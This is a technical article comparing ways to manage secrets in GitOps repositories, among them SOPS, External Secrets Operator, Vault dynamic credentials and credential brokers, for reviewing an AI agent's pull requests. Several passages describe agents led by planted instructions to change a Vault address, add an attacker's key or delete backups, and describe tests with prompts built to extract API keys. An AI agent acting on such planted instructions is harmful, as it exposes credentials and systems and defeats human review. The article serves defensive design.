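  - age: [age1cluster-b..., age1bob...]
  - age: [age1carol...]
```

The cluster can then decrypt the file alone, but decrypting it without the cluster takes any two of Alice, Bob and Carol. The cluster is still a single point of failure. The threshold is a number of groups, not people, so if Alice's key were in two groups, she could decrypt the file alone.

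Alice and Bob can decrypt a file together without either handing over a private key. Bob can run `sops keyservice`, which lets Alice's copy of SOPS send a fragment to his machine for decryption. The connection has no authentication or encryption, so the maintainers advise protecting it with something like an SSH tunnel. After decryption, Alice has the complete data key and could keep it for later. Key groups protect well against one stolen key, but they don't let a team control every later reading. They don't restrict writing either, since anyone with the public keys can generate a new data key and split it.

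### The "payments" change as ciphertext and as plaintext

Suppose that the agent can read the "payments" file and replaces the password with `sops set`, a command that changes one entry. On GitHub, the pull request would look roughly like this:

```
  apiVersion: v1
  kind: Secret
  metadata:
    name: db-creds
    namespace: payments
  stringData:
    username: ENC[AES256_GCM,data:u8Rk...,type:str]
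-   password: ENC[AES256_GCM,data:p67w...,type:str]
+   password: ENC[AES256_GCM,data:Zq1c...,type:str]
  sops:
    age:
      - recipient: age1cluster...
        enc: ...
      - recipient: age1alice...
        enc: ...
-   lastmodified: "2026-07-14T12:00:00Z"
+   lastmodified: "2026-10-05T09:30:00Z"
    encrypted_regex: ^(data|stringData)$
-   mac: ENC[AES256_GCM,data:Kd0x...,type:str]
+   mac: ENC[AES256_GCM,data:W3vn...,type:str]
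```

Any reviewer can see that the username and the recipients are the same as before. Alice, who has a key, can also get a decrypted diff through `textconv`, a Git setting that runs a program on the old and new versions of a file before comparing them. The setup has two parts. A file named `.gitattributes` in the repository assigns matching files to a diff driver, here called `sopsdiffer`:

```
payments/*.yaml diff=sopsdiffer
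```

Alice then tells Git on her own machine what the driver should run:

```
git config diff.sopsdiffer.textconv "sops decrypt"
```

She fetches the agent's branch and runs `git diff`, which might now print:

```
  stringData:
      username: payments_app
-     password: t4Zk9vXw2LqB7nRd
+     password: payments2026
```

Alice would reject this change because the new password is easy to guess. The ciphertext only hints at this through its length, which shows that the password went from 16 characters to 12. By reading the value, she could also see whether the agent had pasted in a placeholder or changed the username to an administrator's account. She would learn much less from reading a random password.

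The decrypted diff is especially useful after `sops rotate`, which changes every ciphertext in a file. If a key holder runs `git diff` and the decrypted output is empty, no value has changed. Reviewers of a bulk re-encryption under Sealed Secrets cannot check this way.

A pull request can still be harmful when its decrypted diff is empty. `sops decrypt` leaves out the `sops` section, which lists the recipients, so if an agent only adds an attacker's key to that list, Alice sees no difference. She should also look at the ordinary diff, either on GitHub or with `git diff --no-textconv`.

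Alice also needs access to both versions to compare them, so if a colleague made her a recipient only last week, she can't decrypt an older one. The pattern in `.gitattributes` should match only encrypted files, because `sops decrypt` fails on a file without SOPS metadata. GitHub has no key and displays only ciphertext, so Alice reads the change on her laptop and approves it on the website. She has to make sure the branch hasn't changed in between, and GitHub's option to require approval of the latest edits helps with this.

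### What readable secrets cost

If Alice can see the new password, she can also see everything else in the file. SOPS uses one data key per file, so a team can't let her read `username` but not `password` unless it splits them into two files. Anyone who can read the file can also change it, since Alice could use the data key to produce a valid replacement for any value.

Each additional reader also adds a key to protect. The original developers of SOPS ranked stolen Amazon credentials as the most likely threat to it and mishandled PGP keys as the second, ahead of any weakness in the encryption itself. In their experience, people copied PGP keys from machine to machine or forgot them on computers they no longer used. The developers had wanted to decrypt secrets only on the target servers, and decrypting a diff on a laptop partly defeats that goal. A team can keep the keys off laptops by decrypting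 in a protected build job.

The same drawback applies to an agent that is a recipient. Under the default MAC setting, the agent needs the data key even to change a label in an encrypted file, so a team that wants it to do routine edits may end up letting it read production passwords. An attacker who takes over the agent can then read every file that lists the agent's key, including old versions in the Git history.

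A team can avoid this by making reviewers recipients and giving the agent only public keys. The agent writes each new credential to a separate file that Alice can decrypt but the agent can't once its session ends. This keeps most of the write-only protection of Sealed Secrets and still lets a person check the value. However, the agent still has the plaintext password during the session in which it encrypts it. If Alice runs an agent on her own laptop, it may also be able to use her private key. By default, SOPS looks for age private keys in a text file in the user's configuration directory, where any program running under that user's account can usually read them.

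## The case for storing only references

External Secrets Operator is an open-source controller that copies credentials into a cluster from a secret store, a separate service such as HashiCorp Vault or AWS Secrets Manager. The repository contains only a reference to an entry in the store. An agent can write this reference without a key, a certificate or the password, but with Sealed Secrets and SOPS, whoever encrypts a new password needs the plaintext.

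Supporters of this approach want to keep even encrypted passwords out of Git. oddbit's *Kubernetes External Secrets* (2021), a blog post about a predecessor of the operator, describes encrypted data in the repository as the main problem with the other tools it considered. The objection has some force, because a developer who leaves a team that uses SOPS can still decrypt the old files in their clone. If the team had used references, the clone would contain only names, and closing the developer's account at the store would stop them from reading anything more, although they would still know the passwords they had already read.

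The other main argument is that a store keeps credentials in one place. Red Hat, which distributes its own version of the operator, says this helps with compliance, lets a team control and audit access centrally, and makes automatic credential rotation possible. Suppose three clusters use the same payment provider token. With Sealed Secrets, each cluster normally has its own certificate, so replacing the token means sealing it three times and merging three changes. If the token is in a store instead, someone changes one entry and all three clusters fetch it.

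Another reason to fill in secrets on the destination cluster, according to Argo CD, is that a secret can then change separately from the application. A team releasing a new version is less likely to apply a password change by accident.

The operator writes each fetched value into an ordinary Kubernetes Secret, so anyone who can run programs in the `payments` namespace can still read the password there. The Kubernetes documentation lists an alternative, the Secrets Store CSI Driver, which mounts values from a store directly into chosen Pods.

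### How a reference becomes a Kubernetes Secret

The operator uses separate objects for access and content, as External Secrets Operator's *Overview* explains. A SecretStore specifies how to reach a store and log in to it, and programs in one namespace can use it. A ClusterSecretStore does the same for the whole cluster. An ExternalSecret specifies which entries to fetch and which Kubernetes Secret to create from them. For "payments", it might look like this:

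```
apiVersion: external-secrets.io/v1
kind: ExternalSecret
metadata:
  name: db-creds
  namespace: payments
spec:
  refreshInterval: 1h0m0s
  secretStoreRef:
    name: payments-store
    kind: SecretStore
  target:
    name: db-creds
  data:
    - secretKey: password
      remoteRef:
        key: payments/db-app
        property: password
```

The operator processes the file in five steps:

1. It finds the SecretStore called `payments-store`.
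2. It connects to the store with the credentials that the SecretStore specifies.
3. It fetches the entry `payments/db-app` and decodes it if necessary.
4. It creates the Kubernetes Secret `db-creds`, following a template if the author supplied one.
5. It keeps the Secret in line with the store by fetching the entry again at intervals.

The only required field under `remoteRef` is `key`, which names the entry in the store. Many teams store a username and password together in one entry, and `property` selects one of them. A third field, `version`, selects a particular version of the entry. Without it, the operator normally fetches the current version.

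The template can help a reviewer when a program needs a database address and password in a single value. The author can write the address in clear text and leave a gap for the password:

```
  target:
    name: db-creds
    template:
      data:
        url: "postgres://payments_app:{{ .password }}@db.internal/payments"
```

A reviewer without access to the store can now see the server and the account name. The author can also keep the template in a separate ConfigMap, a Kubernetes object for ordinary settings, in which case the reviewer has to read that file too.

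Reviewers learn less from references that select entries in bulk. A copy of the operator's documentation on Hugging Face describes a `dataFrom` field that can fetch all the values in an entry or search for entries whose names match a pattern. If an ExternalSecret selects everything under `payments/`, anyone who adds an entry there also adds a credential to the cluster, and its name never appears in the repository. A team that wants reviewers to know which credentials a program receives should list them individually.

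The reviewer should also check the target, because an ExternalSecret can overwrite an existing Secret. By default, the operator reports an error if another controller owns the Secret. If the Secret has no recorded owner, as is normal for one created by hand, the operator takes it over. Sealed Secrets takes over an existing Secret only if an administrator has annotated it first. An author can also set `creationPolicy: Merge`, which makes the operator write its values into an existing Secret and leave the other entries unchanged.

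Deleting a value from the store may not delete it from the cluster either. Under the default deletion policy, the operator keeps the Kubernetes Secret and reports a synchronization error. After a leak, the team therefore has to invalidate the password at the database, as it would with the other tools.

### Whose identity fetches the value

The operator fetches the value using an identity that the SecretStore determines, not the identity of the person or agent who wrote the reference or the reviewer who approved it. This lets an agent propose a reference to a password that it can't read. It also means the store can't reject a reference because its author lacks permission.

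For AWS, a SecretStore can point to a stored access key or to a service account, an identity Kubernetes gives to programs. If it has neither, the operator uses whatever AWS credentials it finds in its own environment. The documentation for Microsoft's Azure Key Vault advises against giving the operator its own identity in most cases, because anyone who can create or use a suitable SecretStore can then read secrets through that identity. It recommends running the operator without Azure permissions and having each SecretStore name a service account in the same namespace as the SecretStore.

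Suppose the service account for `payments` can read only entries that begin with `payments/`. If an agent writes `payroll/db` by mistake, or because an attacker persuaded it to, the store rejects the request even if the reviewer missed the error. A shared identity doesn't provide this protection. *Kubernetes external secrets*, a page in the infrastructure documentation for GOV.UK, the British government's website, describes a shared arrangement. The page, last updated in January 2026, says that AWS Secrets Manager is the source of truth for most of the site's secrets and that all namespaces use a ClusterSecretStore. Limiting which entries each namespace can fetch then requires additional rules. The operator's maintainers suggest restricting which entries developers can read and automatically checking new objects when they reach the cluster.

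Teams often also divide the files by role. In Jackson Laboratory's *GKE External Secrets*, cluster administrators usually set up the SecretStore along with the namespace, and developers commit ExternalSecrets next to their applications. If a team gives its agents the developer's role, an agent's pull request that edits a SecretStore is unusual enough to justify a closer look.

The operator also needs a credential to log in to the store, and that credential can't come from the store itself. One solution is to encrypt it with another tool. In a runbook by the GitHub user derio-net, SOPS encrypts these bootstrap secrets and an administrator applies them by hand. On a cloud provider's servers, the operator can often exchange a service account's token for temporary access, which leaves no permanent password to protect. Red Hat recommends considering short-term credentials of this kind.

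Even with narrow SecretStores, the operator is a valuable target. It can create, read and update Secrets in every namespace, so an attacker who controls it can read them all, including those it did not create.

### Writing from the cluster to the store

A PushSecret object makes External Secrets Operator copy a Kubernetes Secret into a store, which is useful when a program in one cluster generates a credential that programs in other clusters need. The operator repeats the copy every hour by default, according to the schema *PushSecret v1alpha1*. If a second cluster fetches the entry every hour, a new value can take almost two hours to arrive. The separate Reloader project can shorten the wait by triggering a copy when an event arrives, as the operator's *PushSecrets* describes.

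A PushSecret in a pull request deserves at least as much attention as a changed password. It can overwrite an entry that other clusters depend on, or copy the "payments" password to a store where more people can read it. The file names the Secret and its destination, so a reviewer who knows what the object does can spot both problems. By default, deleting the PushSecret leaves the copied value in the store.

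A team that doesn't need this feature can remove most of the risk by giving the operator read-only access to its stores. For Azure Key Vault, for example, pushing a secret requires permission to create and delete secrets, but fetching one does not. Administrators should also control who can create SecretStores, because read-only access to the team's own store doesn't help if someone adds a SecretStore that points to a different store.

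### The "payments" change with and without a commit

Suppose an agent wants "payments" to use a different database account. It edits the reference, and the reviewer sees this diff:

```
    data:
      - secretKey: password
        remoteRef:
-         key: payments/db-app
+         key: payments/db-admin
          property: password
```

A changed reference is much easier to review than a changed ciphertext. The file shows which credential goes to which namespace and the name under which the program will receive it. The reviewer can ask why a payment service needs an administrator's password, and reject the change without seeing any password. However, the reviewer has to rely on the names in the store, because `payments/db-admin` could contain anything.

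Now suppose the agent's task is to replace the existing account's password. The entry is still called `payments/db-app`, so the reference doesn't change. Someone has to set the new password at the database and write it to the store, and neither action changes the repository. In derio-net's runbook, rotating a secret means updating its value in the web interface of Infisical, the store it uses. The operator fetches the new value at its next refresh.

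Changing a password in the external store doesn't involve a pull request, so the rules for approvals and signed commits don't apply. If the agent can write to the store, it can change the production password by itself. If it can't, another person or program has to make the change, because the operator's maintainers consider managing a secret's life cycle outside the scope of their project. A team that moves from encrypted files to references therefore has to decide again who may change a password, and enforce that decision with the store's permissions.

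References let the reviewer read where each credential goes, but the repository no longer shows when a credential's value changes. A changed ciphertext in an encrypted file is weak evidence of a new password, but a reviewer who sees it can at least ask about it. With references, that evidence is in the external store's history and logs, which many reviewers may not be able to open.

### A bad password with a one-hour refresh

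The operator's default refresh interval is one hour. Suppose the operator last fetched the "payments" password at 10:00, and at 10:05 an agent with write access to the store mistakenly replaces that password with the one for the test database. The production database still expects the old password.

| Time | Event | Store | Kubernetes Secret | Running program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:30 | A commit raises the number of copies of "payments" from two to four | old | old | old |
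| 10:00 | The operator refreshes the Secret | old | old | old |
| 10:05 | The agent writes the wrong password to the store | wrong | old | old |
| about 11:00 | The operator refreshes the Secret again | wrong | wrong | old |
| 11:02 | The program restarts and can't connect | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 11:20 | An engineer reverts the last commit | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The engineer sees a failure that began at 11:02 and looks for a recent change. The last commit is from 09:30. Reverting it reduces the number of copies to two and leaves the password as it was, because the reference is the same in both commits. To fix the problem, someone has to restore the old value in the store and either wait for another refresh or force one. External Secrets Operator's *FAQ* explains that changing an annotation on the ExternalSecret is enough to do this:

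```
kubectl annotate es db-creds -n payments force-sync=$(date +%s) --overwrite
```

The restart at 11:02 is a separate step. Most applications load their secrets only when they start, and most controllers don't restart them after an update, according to Stakater's *Restart pods when external secrets change*. Stakater, a software company, makes a tool (also called Reloader) that restarts them automatically. Without such a tool, "payments" would keep using the old password until its next restart, perhaps weeks later, and the engineer would then be looking for a weeks-old change that isn't in Git.

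A correct rotation can cause a different problem, because programs may still be using the old password when the database stops accepting it. If the database had switched to a new password at 10:05 and refused the old one at once, "payments" would have been unable to open new connections for 57 minutes. Teams avoid this by forcing an immediate refresh or by keeping the old password valid until every program has restarted.

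The `refreshTime` in an ExternalSecret's status can help somewhat in finding the cause. External Secrets Operator's *ExternalSecret* defines it as the time when the operator fetched the value and updated the target. But a recent time is normal with hourly refreshes, so it doesn't show whether the value changed.

Authors can change this behaviour with `refreshPolicy`, which has three settings:

- `Periodic`, the default, fetches the value at each interval and whenever someone changes the ExternalSecret's specification.
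- `OnChange` ignores the interval and fetches only when the ExternalSecret changes.
- `CreatedOnce` fetches when it creates the Secret and ignores later changes in the store. It fetches again if someone deletes the Secret.

A team that uses `OnChange` to make every password change follow a commit controls only when the operator fetches the password. The store still determines the value. If an agent corrects a label on the ExternalSecret three weeks after someone changed the password in the store, that harmless-looking edit also brings in the new password. Argo CD's separation of secrets from releases is meant to prevent this kind of accident.

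### Whether the repository still determines the state

OpenGitOps requires the desired state to be versioned and immutable. Whether a reference meets that requirement depends on what counts as the desired state.

Critics can argue that a password is part of the system's state because the system doesn't work without it. With Sealed Secrets, a commit and the cluster's private keys determine the password, while an ordinary reference makes it also depend on when the operator reads the store. A team that builds one cluster on Monday and another on Friday from the same commit can end up with two different passwords, just as a file that asks for the "latest" build can produce two different programs. Red Hat describes Git as the source of truth and calls this the entire premise of GitOps, whereas GOV.UK's documentation gives that role to the store for most secrets.

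Defenders can answer that the desired state is "use the current password of this account", which the repository records completely. Jenkins X's *How to use GitOps and Kubernetes External Secrets for better audit and security* (2021) takes a similar position. Jenkins X, a tool for building and deploying software, keeps the full Git history of other Kubernetes objects. For Secrets, Git records only changes to the location and metadata, and the value is stored elsewhere.

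The defenders' position works well for passwords that another system checks. Suppose a team rolls "payments" back to last week's version because of a bug, and the database password has changed since then. An encrypted password stored in the repository would revert too and stop working, but with a reference, the old version gets the current password and can connect. Restoring exactly what the cluster had last week would follow the principle more closely, but it would be less useful.

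Storing only a reference works less well for a key that signs login tokens, because no second party checks the key. If an attacker or a confused agent replaces it in the store, the team gets no warning from a failed login, and nothing in the repository changes. The team therefore has good reason to want a commit to pin the key's exact value.

### What version pinning restores and what it costs

A team can fix the value by adding a version to the reference. The operator then keeps fetching that version even after someone adds a newer one to the store, and moving to the new value requires a commit:

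```
        remoteRef:
          key: payments/db-app
-         version: "7"
+         version: "8"
          property: password
```

With pinning, the agent's mistake at 10:05 in the earlier example would have created version 8, and the cluster would have stayed on version 7. If someone had merged a commit moving the cluster to version 8, reverting it would have brought the old password back. Pinning therefore restores both the record of each change and the ability to undo it in the cluster.

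A reference pins a secret's value only if its version always refers to the same value. Jackson Laboratory's example for Google's secret store includes a commented-out line that sets `version` to `latest`. A reference with that setting looks pinned but follows every change. A reviewer should check that the field contains a fixed identifier, and an automated policy can do the same. The store also has to keep old versions. If an administrator deletes version 7, a new cluster built from a commit that names it can't get the password.

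The drawback is that rotated credentials no longer reach the cluster automatically. Suppose the store changes the database password every 30 days. After each change, "payments" keeps receiving the old password until someone merges the new version number. If the database rejects the old password immediately, the service can't open new connections until then. If the team keeps the old password valid during the review, a thief who has it can use it for longer, which is part of what rotation was supposed to prevent. After a known leak, the extra approval delays an urgent replacement.

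Pinning also creates many pull requests: a company with 200 pinned credentials that each change every 30 days would need about 2,400 a year, or 47 a week. In each one, the reviewer would see one version number replace another and learn nothing about the password. Reviewers would probably soon approve these changes without thinking. The team could let a program open and merge the pull requests, which would preserve the history but remove the review.

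For most teams, deciding whether to pin each credential makes more sense than pinning all of them or none. A database password that the store rotates automatically can follow the current version, because the database will reject a wrong password and an old one is rarely worth restoring. A signing key that changes once a year is better suited to pinning, since the extra pull request takes little work and a silent replacement could do serious harm. Even then, the reviewer approves version 8 without knowing what it contains and has to trust whoever wrote it to the store.

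## The case for keeping credential values away from agents

With Sealed Secrets, SOPS or an external store, someone, possibly an agent, still has to choose a new password and handle it in plaintext. Supporters of a fourth approach want to separate proposing a credential from issuing it. When the "payments" service needs a database, the agent opens a pull request proposing that it be given access. Another system then creates and delivers the credential, so the agent neither chooses nor sees the password.

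AI companies and security researchers are the main supporters of keeping credential values away from agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends running a proxy outside the agent's environment that adds keys to the agent's requests. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, has built a similar proxy into its sandboxes. Standards bodies have made less progress. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft, lists deployment pipelines that use agents as a possible use case but consists mostly of questions for the public, such as how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. NIST received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Common practice also lags. *The Attack and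 Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, found that agent software still handles secrets ad hoc.

"Payments" needs credentials to reach its database, and the agent needs its own to push a branch or call an outside service. Dynamic credentials and generators mainly help with the database credentials, brokers mainly help with the agent's, and workload identity can help with both.

### Workload identity

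A program with a workload identity can prove what it is without a stored password. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that agents need this because anyone can copy a container image, a model or an API key, and the copies can't be told apart cryptographically. The platform that runs a program can check where it is running and under which account, while a stored key can't show which copy is using it.

SPIFFE is an open framework for such identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. For "payments", the process works roughly like this:

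1. An administrator registers an identity for programs that run in the namespace `payments` under the service account `payments-app`.
2. When "payments" starts, it asks a SPIRE process on the same server for its identity.
3. SPIRE finds out from the operating system and Kubernetes which Pod sent the request, and compares the Pod with the registration.
4. If they match, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate containing the identity and replaces it before it expires.
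5. "Payments" presents the certificate to the database, which checks the signature and looks up what this identity may do.

The agent's pull request then contains no credential in any form:

```
  kind: Deployment
  metadata:
    name: payments
    namespace: payments
  spec:
    template:
      spec:
+       serviceAccountName: payments-app
```

The reviewer no longer has to worry about a weak or planted password, but still has to consider what `payments-app` may do, which depends on its permissions in the database.

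If the database accepts only passwords, a program can still use its identity to get one. According to *AI Identity*, HashiCorp Vault 1.21 lets a program exchange its SPIFFE identity for a Vault token and use the token to fetch secrets.

The identity belongs to the Pod, so any code that runs there can use it. On Google Cloud, programs get access tokens from a metadata server at a fixed network address. *GitOps-Secured AI Workspaces*, a tutorial on Google's developer forum, blocks this address while testing code from agents' pull requests. In its trial run, a script could reach the public internet but not the metadata server. The block works well until the merge, but in production "payments" needs its identity, and any malicious code that got past the review can use it too.

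### Credentials that last an hour

Dynamic credentials suit databases that require a password. A secret store creates a new database account for each request and deletes it when its time is up. HashiCorp's *Database secrets engine* describes how Vault does this:

1. An administrator gives Vault a database user of its own that may create and delete other users.
2. The administrator defines a role in Vault, with the SQL statements that create an account and a time limit. In HashiCorp's example, an account lasts one hour by default and 24 hours at most.
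3. A program logs in to Vault and requests a credential for that role.
4. Vault generates a username and password, runs the SQL statements, and returns the credential with a lease that records when it expires.
5. The program can renew the lease up to the maximum. When the lease ends, Vault revokes the account.

The SQL statements tell a reviewer something that no ciphertext can. This version for "payments" follows an example by Alves, in *True Secrets Auto Rotation with ESO and Vault*:

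```
CREATE ROLE "{{name}}" WITH LOGIN PASSWORD '{{password}}'
  VALID UNTIL '{{expiration}}' INHERIT;
GRANT payments_rw TO "{{name}}";
```

Vault fills in the name, password and expiry time. The last line sets the account's privileges, so if the team keeps its Vault roles in Git, a reviewer can see whether "payments" will get `payments_rw` or an administrator's rights. The reviewer also needs to know what the database allows `payments_rw` to do.

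A stolen password works for much less time, though it may last longer than the default hour. If "payments" keeps renewing its lease, the thief's copy keeps working too, for up to 24 hours. Each account has a unique username, so the database's log can show which instance of a service made a suspicious query.

External Secrets Operator can deliver these credentials as ordinary Kubernetes Secrets. Alves, who works on the operator, sets both the refresh interval and the credential lifetime to one hour, and says the interval can be shorter. A shorter interval is safer because each new credential arrives before the old one expires. If a credential lasts L minutes and the operator fetches a new one every R minutes, the two overlap for L − R minutes. With both at 60 there is no overlap, and even a brief Vault outage could leave "payments" without a valid password, as a reader of the guide pointed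 out. Refreshing every 20 minutes gives a 40-minute overlap, but it also means that about three database accounts are live at any time instead of one.

"Payments" also has to load the new password during the overlap, which usually takes an automatic restart.

### Values that a generator creates

A generator is an object in the repository that makes External Secrets Operator produce a new value instead of fetching an existing one. CloudNativePG's *External Secrets* gives an example for PostgreSQL. CloudNativePG is a controller that runs PostgreSQL databases in Kubernetes, so it can change the password on the database's side as well. Adapted to "payments", the generator would look like this:

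```
apiVersion: generators.external-secrets.io/v1alpha1
kind: Password
metadata:
  name: payments-password
  namespace: payments
spec:
  length: 42
  digits: 5
  symbols: 5
```

An ExternalSecret refers to the generator and sets a 24-hour refresh interval. Each day, the operator generates a random 42-character password and writes it into the Secret, both on its own and inside the connection addresses that programs use. A label on the Secret makes CloudNativePG update the database user's password to match.

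The reviewer can see from the file that a random generator chooses the password, and can reject a change that reduces `length` to 4. Generators also help against planted signing keys. If "payments" signs login tokens with a random string, the operator can generate that string, so no agent or attacker chooses it. The team should set `refreshPolicy: CreatedOnce` for such a key, because a new key every day would invalidate logged-in users' tokens.

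An agent can easily break a login by writing separate ExternalSecrets for the database and "payments" that both use the `payments-password` generator. External Secrets Operator keeps no record of the values a generator produces, and every call produces new ones, so the two sides will get different passwords. Both sides have to read the same Secret, or the team has to copy its value with a PushSecret.

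Generators only work where the system that checks the credential will accept a new value. A payment provider issues its own tokens and won't accept a random string from the cluster. A generated password is also stored in an ordinary Secret, so an agent with permission to read Secrets in `payments` could still see it.

### Brokers that attach the key

A credential broker lets an agent use a key without holding it. In Anthropic's version, the agent sends a request without a credential to a proxy outside its environment. The proxy can check the destination against a list of permitted addresses before it adds the key and forwards the request. It can also log the request. In Docker's sandboxes, the agent has only a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`, and a proxy on the host machine writes the real key into the request. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment that runs such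 a proxy in a separate container beside each agent. An audit had found keys in shell settings and configuration files that every user could read.

A simple proxy lets the agent send any request it likes to a permitted address. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, designed a broker with narrower permissions. Suppose the agent wants a database provider to create an account for "payments":

1. The agent opens a session, and the broker checks with the operating system which process is calling.
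2. The agent asks for permission to make one kind of request, for example a POST to `/databases/payments/accounts` with a body in a fixed format.
3. The broker compares this with the team's policy and then grants it, refuses it or requires further approval.
4. If the broker grants it, the agent receives a handle that works only in this session, for a limited time and number of calls.
5. The agent sends its request with the handle. The broker checks the method, address and body, adds the key and makes the call.
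6. The broker records the call in a log that shows signs of any later tampering.

The format can also restrict what a request contains, for instance by allowing a read-write account but not an administrator account. The provider's response may contain the new account's password. CapSeal removes credentials from responses, but a filter can remove a new password only if it recognises it as a credential. It would be safer for the system that makes the call to write the password straight to the secret store.

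In tests with scripted prompts that tried to extract an API key, two comparison systems that gave the agent direct access leaked the key in every HTTP trial, while CapSeal never leaked it. CapSeal's broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a request, which is negligible next to a model's response time. The tests don't show whether CapSeal's limits would have stopped an unauthorised request, because none of the systems made one, including the two without a broker.

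Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a broker made by their own company, Corvic. They looked for the key in the agent's environment variables, in common file locations and in requests to outside services that echo what they receive, and didn't find it. An authenticated call to GitHub worked. All 16 checks passed, which is encouraging, but the sample is small and comes from a vendor. A call to another service failed because the broker was set up to put the key in the wrong part of the request, so the agent couldn't do its work, although the key stayed secret.

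Encryption makes brokers harder to set up, because most web traffic uses HTTPS and an ordinary proxy can't add a key to a request it can't read. Anthropic describes two solutions. The team can install the proxy's certificate in the agent's environment so that the proxy can decrypt the traffic, or it can give the agent a custom tool that makes the authenticated call from outside that environment. The custom tool is more practical for PostgreSQL connections, which don't use HTTP.

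A broker also can't protect a key that the agent can find somewhere else. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* starts the agent without access to the credentials in the developer's environment variables, but warns that a planted instruction can still make the agent read a secret from the project's files.

### The "payments" change when Vault issues the password

Suppose the team uses dynamic credentials and the agent proposes database access for "payments". The central part of the pull request might be this generator, which logs in to Vault with a service account, as in an example from External Secrets Operator:

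```
+ kind: VaultDynamicSecret
+ metadata:
+   name: payments-db
+   namespace: payments
+ spec:
+   path: /database/creds/payments-rw
+   method: GET
+   provider:
+     server: https://vault.internal:8200
+     auth:
+       kubernetes:
+         mountPath: kubernetes
+         role: payments
+         serviceAccountRef:
+           name: payments-app
```

The five questions about an encrypted password now have different answers:

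| Question | Answer when Vault issues the password | What the reviewer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the right credential? | Vault creates it in the database that the role names | `path`, and the role's database |
| Does it carry the right privileges? | The role's SQL statements set them | the `GRANT` line |
| Who chose it? | Vault generated it at random | that `server` is the team's own Vault |
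| Who else knows it? | Anyone who can read the Secret or the program's memory | who can read Secrets or run programs in `payments` |
| Where will it be usable? | In `payments`, until it expires | the namespace, the time limits and the database's network rules |

The third question almost disappears, and the second and fourth become questions about permissions. Reviewers can only partly answer those two from the diff above, because the SQL statements and the cluster's access rules are in other files, or outside Git if the team configures Vault by hand.

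The `server` line deserves particular attention. If an attacker persuaded the agent to change the address, the operator would try to log in to the new server with the `payments-app` token. Whoever runs that server could return a password of their choice and might be able to use the token at the real Vault.

### Services that issue only long-lived keys

Critics can point out that many services don't offer short-lived credentials. HashiCorp's *Dynamic secrets management* lists AWS, PostgreSQL and GitHub among the systems for which Vault can issue them, but a payment provider may offer only a permanent token that a person copies from its website. Vault supports Amazon's ElastiCache for Redis, but not with dynamic accounts.

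Vault offers static roles for such databases. The account stays the same, and Vault changes its password on a schedule. The agent still doesn't need to see the password, but every program that uses the role shares one account, so the database's log no longer shows which program made a query.

A person has to put the payment provider's token in the store. The agent can then write a reference to it for "payments", or call the provider through a broker if its own task requires that. This keeps the token away from the agent but doesn't shorten the token's lifetime. HashiCorp recommends adopting dynamic credentials in phases, so most teams will probably have both static and dynamic credentials for some time.

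### Where the first credential comes from

A system that issues credentials needs one itself. Vault needs a database user that can create other users, and HashiCorp strongly recommends changing that user's password right after setup so that only Vault has it. Alves and CloudNativePG both advise against using a stored token for External Secrets Operator's login to Vault in production, and Alves prefers a service account.

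Red Hat (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the controller's access to Git. A generator requests GitHub tokens that last at most 60 minutes and work only for chosen repositories. The generator needs a signing key from GitHub to request these tokens, and Red Hat recommends keeping that key in an external store.

One well-protected key is better than dozens of passwords in files and agent sessions, especially if no agent ever handles it, but that key is also much more valuable to an attacker. A stolen "payments" password gives access to one account, while anyone who controls Vault's database user can create new accounts at will. Workload identity has the same weakness, since anyone with SPIRE's signing key can impersonate any program. The standards for applying workload identity to agents are also unfinished. *AI Identity* notes that the security section of one Internet Engineering Task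 Force draft still reads "TODO Security".

### Misuse without theft

The most serious weakness of keeping credential values away from agents is that an agent can do harm with a credential it never sees. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the payment service receives a valid credential and pays. Nobody stole the credential, and the payment service couldn't tell that the request had come from an e-mail.

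In the "payments" example, an instruction planted in a bug report could lead the agent to delete the database's backups through its broker, which would add a valid key as it does for every permitted request. Kenney and colleagues scored the risk of several threats with and without a broker, multiplying likelihood by impact on a scale up to 25. With a broker, the score for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for planted instructions fell only from 25 to 12, and for a key with excessive permissions from 20 to 15. These scores are judgments, not measurements, but the pattern makes sense because a hidden key still has the same permissions.

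Their remedy combines the broker with narrow permissions, fixed rules that a program enforces outside the model, and human approval for destructive actions. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a stricter form of approval, in which a person signs a mandate limiting what the agent may do and can also approve individual actions.

GitOps already has an approval step for pull requests, so a team can limit the agent's broker to opening them and have the controller request database access after the merge. The agent then can't delete the backups, but it can still propose changing `payments-rw` to `payments-admin`. If the reviewer approves that line without reading it, and the service account is allowed to use the role, Vault will issue a valid administrator password.

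## Whether the readable fields can carry the review

Under all four approaches, a reviewer mostly reads the text around a credential, such as its namespace, the keys that can decrypt it, and the store or role it comes from. People disagree about whether that is enough.

The case for relying on these fields is that they decide who can read a value and where the cluster delivers it. A reviewer learns much more from an unfamiliar recipient or a different namespace than from 32 random characters. For similar reasons, External Secrets Operator's *Security Best Practices* recommends restricting which stores an ExternalSecret may use and which prefixes its keys may have, and blocking connections to any kind of store the team doesn't need.

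The objection is that a field does nothing until software acts on it. The line `namespace: payments` keeps a password inside `payments` only if the controller blocks delivery anywhere else, and a controller with a bug may not. A rule about the field also has no effect unless something checks that it is followed.

### What a change in each field means

In a SOPS file, the recipients matter most, but several other settings affect who can read a value or where it goes:

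| SOPS field | What a change means |
|---|---|
| Recipients in the `sops` section | A new entry gives another key holder access. Removing one limits only future reading. |
| `key_groups` and `shamir_threshold` | A lower threshold means that fewer keys can decrypt the file. |
| `encrypted_regex` and similar patterns | SOPS may leave a value in clear text the next time someone encrypts the file. |
| `mac_only_encrypted` | Edits to plain fields no longer cause a MAC mismatch. |
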